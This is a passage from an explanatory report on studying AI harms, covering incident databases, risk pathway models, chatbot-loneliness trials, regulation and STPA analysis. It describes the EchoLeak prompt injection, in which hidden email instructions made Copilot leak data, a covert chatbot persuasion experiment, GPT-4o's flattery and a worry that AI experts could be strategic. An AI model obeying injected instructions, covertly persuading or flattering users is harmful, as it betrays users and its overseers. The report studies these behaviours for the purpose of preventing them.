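People can't report an AI incident if they don't know that AI was involved. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a program that gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult the program, and some let the police see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with severe pain have trouble getting medicine. A patient who is refused may not know that a score influenced the doctor's decision.

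Other victims don't know they have lost anything. LinkedIn's search algorithm apparently once favoured men's profiles. A woman whom a recruiter never found would not have received a rejection that she could complain about. Cases like this tend to reach a database because a researcher or journalist tested the system, so the AIID's coverage of them depends on which systems outsiders have been able to test.

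*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes this difficulty, citing an earlier paper, *Beyond the Individual*, which calls it the "knowledge gap problem". The earlier paper adds that people who do find out they were harmed may decide the harm is too small to be worth challenging. Harm to society also appears after a delay, which makes its cause harder to trace.

The companies that run AI systems also miss some harms. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They warn that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harm and must then rely on reports from those affected. If those people don't know that AI was involved, the harm may go unrecorded. In fraud cases, even an investigator may not know whether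 a criminal wrote a convincing email alone or with AI. Jackson and colleagues call it challenging to determine how far AI, rather than humans, is responsible for an incident.

A pathway model can include harm that victims don't recognise, because the modeller starts from the system and asks whom it might affect. For NarxCare, the model would show a high score worrying a doctor, who then withholds medicine from a patient. The modeller would still need data on how often this happens, which patients' complaints would not provide.

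### Harm without precedent

No database can contain an event that has never happened, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies this lack of historical data as a main obstacle to estimating AI risk. An empty record is weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years. Ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%. This limit also assumes that the annual chance stayed the same. If an AI system first became able to help cause the disaster last year, the previous nine years provide almost no evidence about the current risk.

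When a new kind of harm occurs, editors can record it before anyone has a good category for it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now be classified as "other" under a taxonomy built around the technologies in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Changing the categories would solve that problem but make it harder to compare new records with old ones.

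### What modellers leave out

Modellers can describe events that have never happened, but only those they think of. Hoffmann notes that developers find it difficult to anticipate every possible misuse of a model. For example, people used image labels to make Google's search engine display portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers", a misuse that its designers are unlikely to have listed. Earlier researchers had listed nearly every kind of harm that Li and colleagues found, but knowing that search engines can spread hatred is not enough to predict that particular misuse.

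A modeller may also foresee a technical error but not what people will do next. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Anyone assessing such a detector would expect false alarms. As Jiao and colleagues point out, this one became serious because the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Someone who modelled only the software would miss this, but an STPA analyst would have a better chance of catching it because they include the school and the police in the control structure.

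Across 1,331 incidents, Jiao and colleagues linked harm more often to misuse, governance and the deployment setting than to defects in the model. They call the result provisional because their two coders agreed only moderately on which failure to assign to an incident. News reports also tend to cover schools and police in more detail than a model's internal workings, so the study may undercount defects.

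Both approaches can also miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. Suppose an AI shopping assistant overcharges two million people by $3 each. The total damage is $6 million, about as much as seven of SaferAI's ransomware attacks. But few customers would call a newspaper over $3, so the case might never reach an incident database. A modeller looking for severe harms might also drop it if they measure severity by the loss per customer rather than the total for the product.

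Both approaches can miss such harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individuals' reports about a particular system and analysing them together. It contrasts this with an AIID record that describes New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, rather than a specific failure of the system. Individual reports could reveal a pattern of small errors that journalists and modellers had missed, if the people affected can recognise the errors.

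Finally, each approach can miss harms outside its chosen subject. The software security organisation OWASP publishes an expert ranking of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested the ranking against records from AIAAIC and three lists of software vulnerabilities. Language models sorted the records and placed 2,394 of them, more than a third, outside the ranking's scope. These included cases of facial recognition misidentifying people, hiring tools discriminating, and recommendation systems radicalising users.

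The analysis attributes this gap to the choice of records, not to a fault in the ranking. That is fair, since a list of language-model vulnerabilities shouldn't be expected to cover facial recognition. But it also means these harms could not count as evidence against the ranking, however common or serious they were. A company could address all ten risks and still use a hiring tool that discriminates.

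Broader models involve a similar choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that a central challenge is making risk models comprehensive enough. SaferAI's nine quantified models all concern cyberattacks, and Chin's six flowcharts all concern catastrophes. None of them would have helped an Arkansas official find out why disabled people were losing hours of care. The official could have found the error by checking how the algorithm handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, but someone first had to decide that a program for allocating home care was worth modeling.

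## How causal claims about AI harm can be tested

Different claims about AI harm need different evidence. An investigator trying to establish whether an AI system caused a particular harm needs records of what the system did and a way to judge what would have happened without it. Researchers studying whether chatbots make people lonelier need to compare people who use them with similar people who don't. Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to test, because there may be no events to compare them with.

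### What a single incident can establish

One well-documented incident can prove that a kind of harm is possible. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to click on anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines this vulnerability, called EchoLeak.

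A good record also shows the order of events. If data had started leaking before the email arrived, investigators would have had to look for another cause. But the right order doesn't prove causation. Someone who becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot may have turned to it because they already felt low.

EchoLeak can't show how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers were looking for one that worked. The counterfactual is simple, since without the email Copilot would not have leaked the data by that route. It is harder to determine which change to Copilot would have prevented the leak. Its language model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults might need different fixes, and the public advisories don't give enough detail to tell which one occurred.

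### The records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues list the records that could settle such questions. AI companies hold most of them:

| Record | What it contains | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, emails and web pages the system read, its written reasoning, its actions, the output of its filters, timestamps | Whether an input steered the system off course, and at what point it went wrong |
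| System documentation and access | Exact version, training methods, change logs, settings, access to the model itself | Whether a recent update introduced the fault, and whether it happens again in a rerun |
| Tool records | Tools and permissions the system had, the requests it made, error messages, the state of the tool before and after | Whether a tool failed, or gave the system more power than the task needed |

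News reports seldom include the details needed to identify a cause, so database editors who rely on them often have to use broad categories. Ezell and colleagues borrow an example from Paeth and colleagues, in which the same vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries. One follows unexpected braking, and the other happens because the vehicle misidentifies a stop sign. An annotator with little information might attribute both to "distribution shift", meaning that conditions on the road differed from those in the training data. An engineer who then improved the recognition of stop signs might wrongly believe that this had fixed the cause of both accidents.

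The same kinds of record would have settled much of the argument about Tessa. Cass's change log would show when the generative component was deployed, and its activity logs would show whether that component or a stored script produced each piece of dieting advice.

Sometimes a change log is almost enough by itself to identify the cause of a harm. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. OpenAI had more difficulty explaining why an update that April made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. It had complete access to the model but could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, "may have played a part" when combined.

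An investigator in OpenAI's position could rebuild the model without one of the changes and see whether the flattery stopped. But if the changes affect one another, the investigator may need to test combinations of them, and five changes produce 32 possible versions.

Reruns like these are an advantage of investigating software. Suppose an AI agent leaks data in 80 of 100 reruns with a malicious email in its inbox, and in none of 100 without it. The investigator has measured what happens without the email instead of having to imagine it. But a faithful rerun requires the exact model, its settings and all the input it received, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep all three. A model's written reasoning is less dependable evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

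Companies delete many of these records quickly. When the paper came out, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies stored nothing by default. Thirty days may be long enough to investigate a leaked file, but a family might not connect a relative's decline with a chatbot until much later.

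### Chatbots and loneliness

To test whether chatbots make people lonely, researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different kinds. Rerunning the chatbot can't show this, because the harm depends on how people respond.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). People who took the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

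Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. In Knox and colleagues' companion graph, users withdraw from other people partly out of guilt and duty towards the AI. This experiment suggests that people can also withdraw without any attachment to a chatbot, because they ask AI for help instead of asking other people.

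The participants knew how long they had given up AI for, so some may have made an effort to see friends. They also rated their own loneliness. A p-value of 0.03 is moderate evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot instead. They adjusted a pattern in the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions that were more or less inclined to behave like a friend. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. This is about as close as anyone can get to testing a single arrow in a causal graph, because the researchers altered one trait and left the rest of the system largely alone.

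The friendlier versions made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about as much. But they had no discernible effect on emotional health or on social health, which included loneliness. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect within four weeks is very unlikely. The trial supports an arrow from a friendly manner to attachment, but not one from a friendly manner to loneliness, at least over a month.

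Attachment was greatest with a moderately friendly chatbot and lower with the friendliest. An arrow from friendliness to attachment in a causal diagram doesn't show this drop, so a designer relying on it could wrongly assume that a friendlier chatbot always produces more attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly missed the chatbot while liking it less, which they regard as a signal of dependence. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one. This rate is worrying for products with millions of users, but the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of these people would suffer harm.

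These results are compatible with what happened when people gave up AI, because Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with hardly using it, while Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones. If AI makes people lonelier mainly because they ask it for help instead of asking colleagues and friends, a cold chatbot may make them just as lonely as a warm one.

A randomised trial can include findings that are only correlations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or talk, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This finding is correlational because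 participants decided how long to continue after the first five minutes, but the paper reports it under a heading stating that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

People who used the more expressive voice version talked to the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. The main analysis adjusts for this time, although the voice itself had probably lengthened the conversations. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the comparison between voice and text, even in a randomised trial. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness might have been due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

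Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. A University of British Columbia trial, described in the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), assigned 296 new students to spend two weeks doing one of three things daily: chatting with a supportive AI "friend", texting another student they didn't know, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, so the chatbot was no better than a journal at reducing loneliness, although it improved students' mood. The researchers caution that they did not find chatbots harmful, and that people with fewer chances to socialise than students might benefit more.

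*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games, which were more habit-forming.

None of these experiments lasted much longer than a month, and the feared harms may take years to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and concluded that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. Users also chose how much to rely on a companion, so something else in their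 lives may have affected both their use of AI and their well-being.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this literature, describes dependency-like use and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups but not yet measured as causal effects on whole populations. That still seems right for dependence. The deactivation experiment meaningfully improves the evidence on displacement, but it needs to be repeated over a longer period.

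### What lawsuits over suicides can prove

Average effects over a few weeks are weak evidence about the deaths of young people that have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental-health crises indicate more dangerous pathways for vulnerable users. They also monitored participants' welfare throughout. Any ethical trial must do this, so researchers should step in before a dangerous conversation runs its course.

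Suicide is also too rare for a trial of ordinary size. Suppose it kills 10 in every 100,000 people in some group each year, and heavy chatbot use raises this to 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need nearly 800,000 people in each arm of a trial for a year. A more realistic study would follow existing users, as the FDA did when it compared 2.2 million patients taking diabetes drugs. Researchers would need chatbot companies' usage data, health records, and a good way to adjust for the possibility that people in distress use chatbots more.

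*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) at least surveyed the right people, 202 users of AI for emotional support, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. It asked them whether a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The analysis adjusts for distress and several other differences between users, but people in a worse state may still have prompted worse replies or remembered more of the bad ones. The estimate of millions of harmful chatbot responses a year doesn't show how often chatbots cause injury either, because nobody knows what share of those responses lead to one.

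A lawsuit can produce evidence that a randomized trial cannot, because a court can order a company to hand over the complete conversations, internal warnings and records of model changes that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. Those documents may prove that a chatbot supplied a method of suicide or told someone to hide their plans from their parents. They may also show that the person had made the plans before opening the app. An investigator can replay the conversation with a safer model to find out how it would have replied, but no one can observe what the person would have done after reading that reply.

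A civil court generally has to decide only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, but group statistics can be little help with that. In the invented example, 15 of every 100,000 heavy users die by suicide instead of 10. If chatbots never prevent a suicide, they caused 5 of those 15 deaths. A family with no other evidence could show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot was responsible, so every family might lose even though chatbots caused five deaths.

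The same figures would also result if chatbots prevented 3 of the original 10 deaths and caused 8 new ones. In that case, they would have caused 8 of the 15 deaths among heavy users, which is more than half. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish between the two explanations, because it would measure only the net increase of 5. The conversations might help, since they could show whether the chatbot had introduced the idea of suicide or talked the user through it.

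A family can win a lawsuit over a suicide even if chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause. People don't sue when a chatbot helps a relative, for example by persuading him to call a friend, so the number of lawsuits can't show the overall effect. A settlement provides even less evidence about causes, because it usually ends the case without a finding. Courts are well placed to establish what a product did to one person, but a regulator who wants to know whether such products raise the suicide rate also needs a large study of users.

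### An experiment on covert persuasion

Researchers have measured one widely feared pathway from beginning to end, in which someone secretly programs a popular chatbot to push a political view, the chatbot inserts arguments for it into ordinary conversations, and users gradually change their minds without noticing why.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

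Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Earlier experiments had given good reason to expect a strong effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people had text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, and those about British policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the AI moved opinions about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. But the researchers had arranged the conversations, which in an event tree means setting the probability that the user discusses the policy at all to 100%. Velez and colleagues did not arrange for users to discuss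 the policy, and most of the effect disappeared.

This tests the whole pathway much better than a persuasion contest does. It is also better than Tadepalli's own argument that superhuman persuasion should be visible in the world by now and isn't, because a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to notice or trace to AI.

The experiment leaves open whether covert arguments persuade people who hear them, since economic policy may rarely come up when someone wants help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. A chatbot could have more influence if it gave slanted answers on a subject people constantly ask about, such as their health, or if it steered conversations towards politics, though users would be more likely to notice the steering.

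A one-point shift might still decide a very close vote. However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's own view, while a real propagandist would push everyone in the same direction. If half of voters already agreed with the propagandist, only the other half could be persuaded, and the overall swing would be about half a point. People who model this risk should now give the covert route a low weight, at least for subjects that rarely come up, and look more closely at what makes people choose to discuss politics with an AI.

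### Ten years without a disaster

Models of rare catastrophes are much harder to check. Suppose one team of modellers puts the chance of an AI-enabled disaster at a constant 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. These forecasts have very different implications for policy, but a decade could easily pass without a disaster under either:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 30 quiet years |
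|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |

Someone who at first considered the 1% and 10% forecasts equally credible should raise the probability of the 1% forecast only from 50% to 72% after ten quiet years. It would take 32 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If a disaster happened in the eleventh year, after ten quiet ones, the odds would become about 4 to 1 in favour of the 10% forecast.

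Jackson and colleagues contrast models of AI catastrophe with flood models, which actuaries can compare with records of past floods. The experts at their workshop did not agree on how much validation a model of AI catastrophe needs before anyone should use it.

The early steps of a pathway can provide faster tests because they happen more often than the final disaster. Suppose the 1% team expects 2 serious attempts a year and the 10% team expects 20. If investigators detect every attempt and find three in a year, the 10% team is almost certainly wrong about the number of attempts. But if investigators detect only 15% of attempts, the 10% team should expect them to find three. Counting attempts also won't show which team is right if they agree on the number of attempts and disagree only about how many succeed.

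### Whether the attacks of autumn 2026 can check cyber models

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to offer a better test. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attacks by people using AI rise markedly since September. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind.

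Almost everyone who models AI and cybercrime expected attacks to increase, so an increase alone can't show whose model is better. For a useful test, the modeller has to record in advance a prediction that could fail, such as the number of attacks on medium-sized companies in the last quarter of the year.

SaferAI's published estimates aren't ready for such a test, because they describe the best AI of October 2025. The team would have to enter the newer models' benchmark scores and get a new forecast. It would also have to account for the possibility that defenders have improved their security or started using AI themselves.

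The rise could have other explanations. Investigators who expect to find AI may look harder for it, and may label an attack as AI-assisted on evidence they would once have ignored. Companies may report more attacks because the subject is in the news. More people may have turned to cybercrime for reasons unrelated to AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, so a model might match one set of figures but not another.

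Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing types of attack. Suppose that reports of attacks that AI makes much easier rise by 80%, while reports of attacks that AI hardly helps rise by 50%. Better reporting and a general growth in crime could explain the 50%. If those influences affected both types equally, AI would account for the remaining increase of about 20% (1.8 ÷ 1.5). If both types had risen by 80%, AI would be an unlikely explanation for any of the rise. Researchers would need to choose the types before seeing the figures, so that they could not pick a comparison that suited their model.

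The agency describes attacks as cheaper and more persistent, which suggests that AI is increasing the number of attempts more than it is giving attackers new abilities. If attempts are in fact rising, this slightly favours SaferAI's human experts, who gave higher estimates for such quantities than the simulated experts did.

### Testing the parts of a risk model

The workshop's participants proposed several checks that don't require a catastrophe. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies each input across its plausible range and sees how much the result changes. For example, SaferAI's ransomware model includes estimates from simulated experts. With the best AI of October 2025, their range for the number of criminal groups ran from 4 to 58, which can change the estimated damage more than fourteenfold. Their range for the chance of completing the encryption step ran from 69%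 to 93%, which can change it by only about a third. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore refine the estimate of the number of groups before studying the encryption step.

A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a model predicts damage of $20 million a year. If both the number of attacks and their chance of success double, the damage rises to $80 million. Whichever input the modeller doubles first seems to add $20 million, and the other $40 million. The Shapley method averages over both orders and attributes $30 million to each input.

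The modeller can repeat this with estimates from different experts. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same, the model's arithmetic and structure are at least coherent, but the experts could all be wrong in the same way about how criminals work. Simulated experts deserve particular suspicion because they are AI models, and Jackson and colleagues worry that such models could become biased, or even strategic, when they estimate the risks of systems like themselves.

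The most convincing proposal is partial validation, which means testing one part of a model by experiment instead of relying on expert opinion for that part. For example, an uplift study can have novice hackers attempt a challenge.

Testing a causal claim with a trial can be expensive because it may take many participants. The experts in SaferAI's pilot study expected AI to raise the chance of deploying working malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A trial would need about 330 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, and about 1,250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Small studies will often miss an effect that would matter across thousands of attacks, so a null result from one doesn't prove that AI makes no difference. Even a large study leaves open whether people who succeed in a challenge would also succeed against a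 company whose security staff are trying to stop them.

How much testing a causal model needs depends on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate, or even a lower bound, may be enough to choose which safeguard to work on first, whereas enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. Most participants also wanted modellers to revisit their estimates not only on fixed dates but whenever the evidence changes substantially, for instance when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack is discovered.

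## What designers and regulators can do with each

Suppose that in 2022, before Cass added a generative component to the chatbot Tessa, its engineers had a database of earlier chatbot failures and a diagram of the steps by which Tessa could harm someone. If the database showed that another health chatbot had given dangerous advice in answer to an ordinary question, they could have asked Tessa the same question after every update. The diagram would have shown them where to put safeguards, such as a filter for calorie targets, or a rule that the psychologists who designed Tessa must try each new version before the software is changed. The database would have helped only if it included a failure like Tessa's. For the diagram to help, whoever drew it would have had to think of a software upgrade.

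### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

Hoffmann argues that each of the six mechanisms of harm she found in the AIID needs its own countermeasures. The ones below are plausible, although nobody has tested them on these cases:

| Mechanism | Case | Possible countermeasure | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images | A ban | Lawmakers |
| AI misuse | Fraud with cloned voices | Proof of the speaker's consent before the software copies a voice | Developer |
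| Attack on an AI system | An email with hidden instructions that make an assistant leak data | No power to send data out without a person's approval | Developer or customer |
| AI failure | The Arkansas algorithm's errors with diabetes and cerebral palsy | Hand-checked test cases for each condition before launch | Vendor and state agency |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers who confirmed the English-test software's suspicions | Reviewers who listen before they see the software's verdict, and a halt if it flags most candidates | Testing company |
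| Integration harm | Gunfire alerts that delayed Chicago's police | A limit on dispatches, and a trial in a few districts first | Police |

In July 2026 the European Union (EU) adopted a ban like the one in the first row. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 and prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The legal text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Hoffmann often couldn't tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. The ban removes this difficulty for regulators because a careless developer can break the law in either case.

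In other cases, a designer who misidentifies the mechanism behind a harm will waste money. If Chicago's police had treated their slow response times as an AI failure, they might have bought a more accurate gunfire detector, but accurate alerts would still have drawn officers away from emergency callers.

### Giving an AI companion an ending

Knox and colleagues' causal graph gives designers something to change before any incident happens. It lists five causes of companion relationships that never end, and a designer could respond to four of them directly:

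- **Commercial incentives:** judge product managers by how users are doing after six months instead of by how many still subscribe.
- **Short design cycles:** have volunteers use a test version for a year, so that designers see the late stages of a relationship.
- **Design for immediate wishes:** ask new users how long they want to keep the companion, and remind them of their answer.
- **Lack of norms:** publish a procedure for saying goodbye that competitors can copy.

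Nobody can change the fifth, the companion's digital nature, though a writer can still give its story a conclusion.

The graph doesn't show how large a change designers should make. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot, so making a very friendly companion slightly less friendly might increase attachment. Companies with millions of users can test such changes in randomised trials fairly cheaply, but they would have to measure users' well-being months later, rather than whether people keep using the product, which is more commonly measured.

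Past cases are useful here too. People grieved over AIBO robot dogs and Tamagotchis, and a designer who knew the causal graph but not this history might add a sudden ending and cause the same distress.

### What engineers can't learn from the news

McGregor built the AIID mainly for engineers, product managers and risk officers, but news stories rarely explain a fault well enough for an engineer to avoid it. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism. They used all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, with their 4,743 attached reports, to study how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after an AI system does harm.

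The AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, hoping that companies would explain their failures as they do in computer security. Of the 163 reports with this tag, 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Some recorded what victims or legislators had done. Others quoted a company's answer to a journalist, which often blamed a supplier or the user. Only five came from a developer or deployer that came forward voluntarily, and those promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned. For example, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*, but engineers elsewhere could have learned very little from it.

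Official investigations are much more useful to engineers. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The analysis identified 24 sources of risk, including problems with the technology, the organisation and its culture. The analyst could do this because public investigators had released detailed findings, which most AI incidents lack.

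The study's own findings are more useful to lawmakers. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was clear whom to hold responsible. Yet these cases made up 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Another 9.4% of incidents had no known developer or deployer, and four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. They made up 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. For example, when fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach pupils about AI, the police investigated, and people called for new laws.

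Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable culprit doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Their figures support a narrower claim, that deepfakes provoke public demands for action. If nobody knows who made a deepfake, any tagged response must come from someone other than the maker, so the comparison doesn't show that anonymous makers face more consequences than Microsoft does. The numbers are also small, since only 48 incidents had a response.

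The researchers suggest more tentatively that companies respond better to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft began an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, but offered only the blog post after Tay. Two incidents from different years are weak evidence for a general rule, but a regulator could check whether companies answer individuals who complain about AI, and give those individuals a public body to complain to if they don't.

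### Google's quota outage

STPA, which works back from losses to missing controls, can give engineers the detail that news stories lack if they can examine the system's internal workings. Google first used it in 2020, according to slides from a conference held by the computing association USENIX (2025). *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which USENIX published, describes how the company's reliability engineers apply STPA.

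Their main example is a program that cuts the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 this program received a false, very low usage figure for a critical service, so it calculated a quota far below the service's needs. It delayed the cut for several weeks to give people time to intervene, but it sent no warning that a cut was coming. It then reduced the quota and caused a significant outage.

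An analyst using STPA would ask when cutting a quota is unsafe, and then what could cause the program to cut it anyway. The program might make a mistake or receive false information. The quota system might never receive the program's command, or might carry it out wrongly. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas but understood less about where it got its data. The analysis led them to redesign parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to quotas.

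The article reports that Google has found hundreds of possible causes of outages this way and fixed them in advance, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) also says his team at Google prevented major incidents by using the method at the design stage. These claims come from people who promote the method, and they are about outages that didn't happen. Some of the faults might never have caused an outage, and ordinary testing might have caught others.

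The quota example may also rely on hindsight, because the article doesn't say whether anyone analysed the program before it failed. A missing warning is much easier to notice after it has contributed to an outage. Google could measure how many outages STPA prevents by applying it to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar systems and comparing outages in the two halves over the next few years.

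Teaching the method is also hard. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees never tried STPA on their own system. Google responded with short tutorials and a recorded course with homework.

A company as small as Cass could start with just the diagram of controls and feedback. Holthaus describes a four-box diagram from Google that immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. A diagram for Tessa could also have had four boxes, for NEDA, Cass, the software and the visitor. If Thompson's account is right, it would have shown that NEDA got no notice when Cass changed the software.

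### What the law asks for

To find out what has gone wrong with AI systems already in use, a regulator needs incident reports. To judge a new model that could cause a disaster, it needs a pathway model, because it can't wait for the disaster. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have created duties of both kinds:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Reports of serious incidents |
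| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.3 | Companies that sign the code | Models of how systemic risks could lead to harm |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Companies that sign the code | Monitoring after release |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Companies that sign the code | Incident reports, including the chain of events and root cause |
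| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | A public safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Reports of critical safety incidents |

The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. In November 2025 the European Commission published a form for reporting incidents involving these models, and Digital Policy Alert notes that the form's fields follow Commitment 9.

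The code gives regulators a chance to combine the two approaches. A company that signs it has to model the pathways to harm in advance and, if an incident occurs, report the chain of events behind it. The EU's AI Office could then compare the report with the model to see whether the company missed that pathway and, if it didn't, ask why the safeguards on it failed.

Not all of these duties are in effect. An EU amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute text, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Steptoe (2026) notes that the amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. According to ComplexDiscovery, it also kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's full enforcement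 role.

The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) had given August 2026 as its starting date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

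Even after that, the high-risk rules will cover older systems only if their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer could keep using a recruitment program released in November 2027, and its provider might never have to report an incident. The number of reports is therefore likely to rise for several years as new systems replace old ones, even if AI does no more harm. Anyone who uses these reports to follow trends will need to know how many systems the law covered each year.

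### When a harm counts as caused by AI

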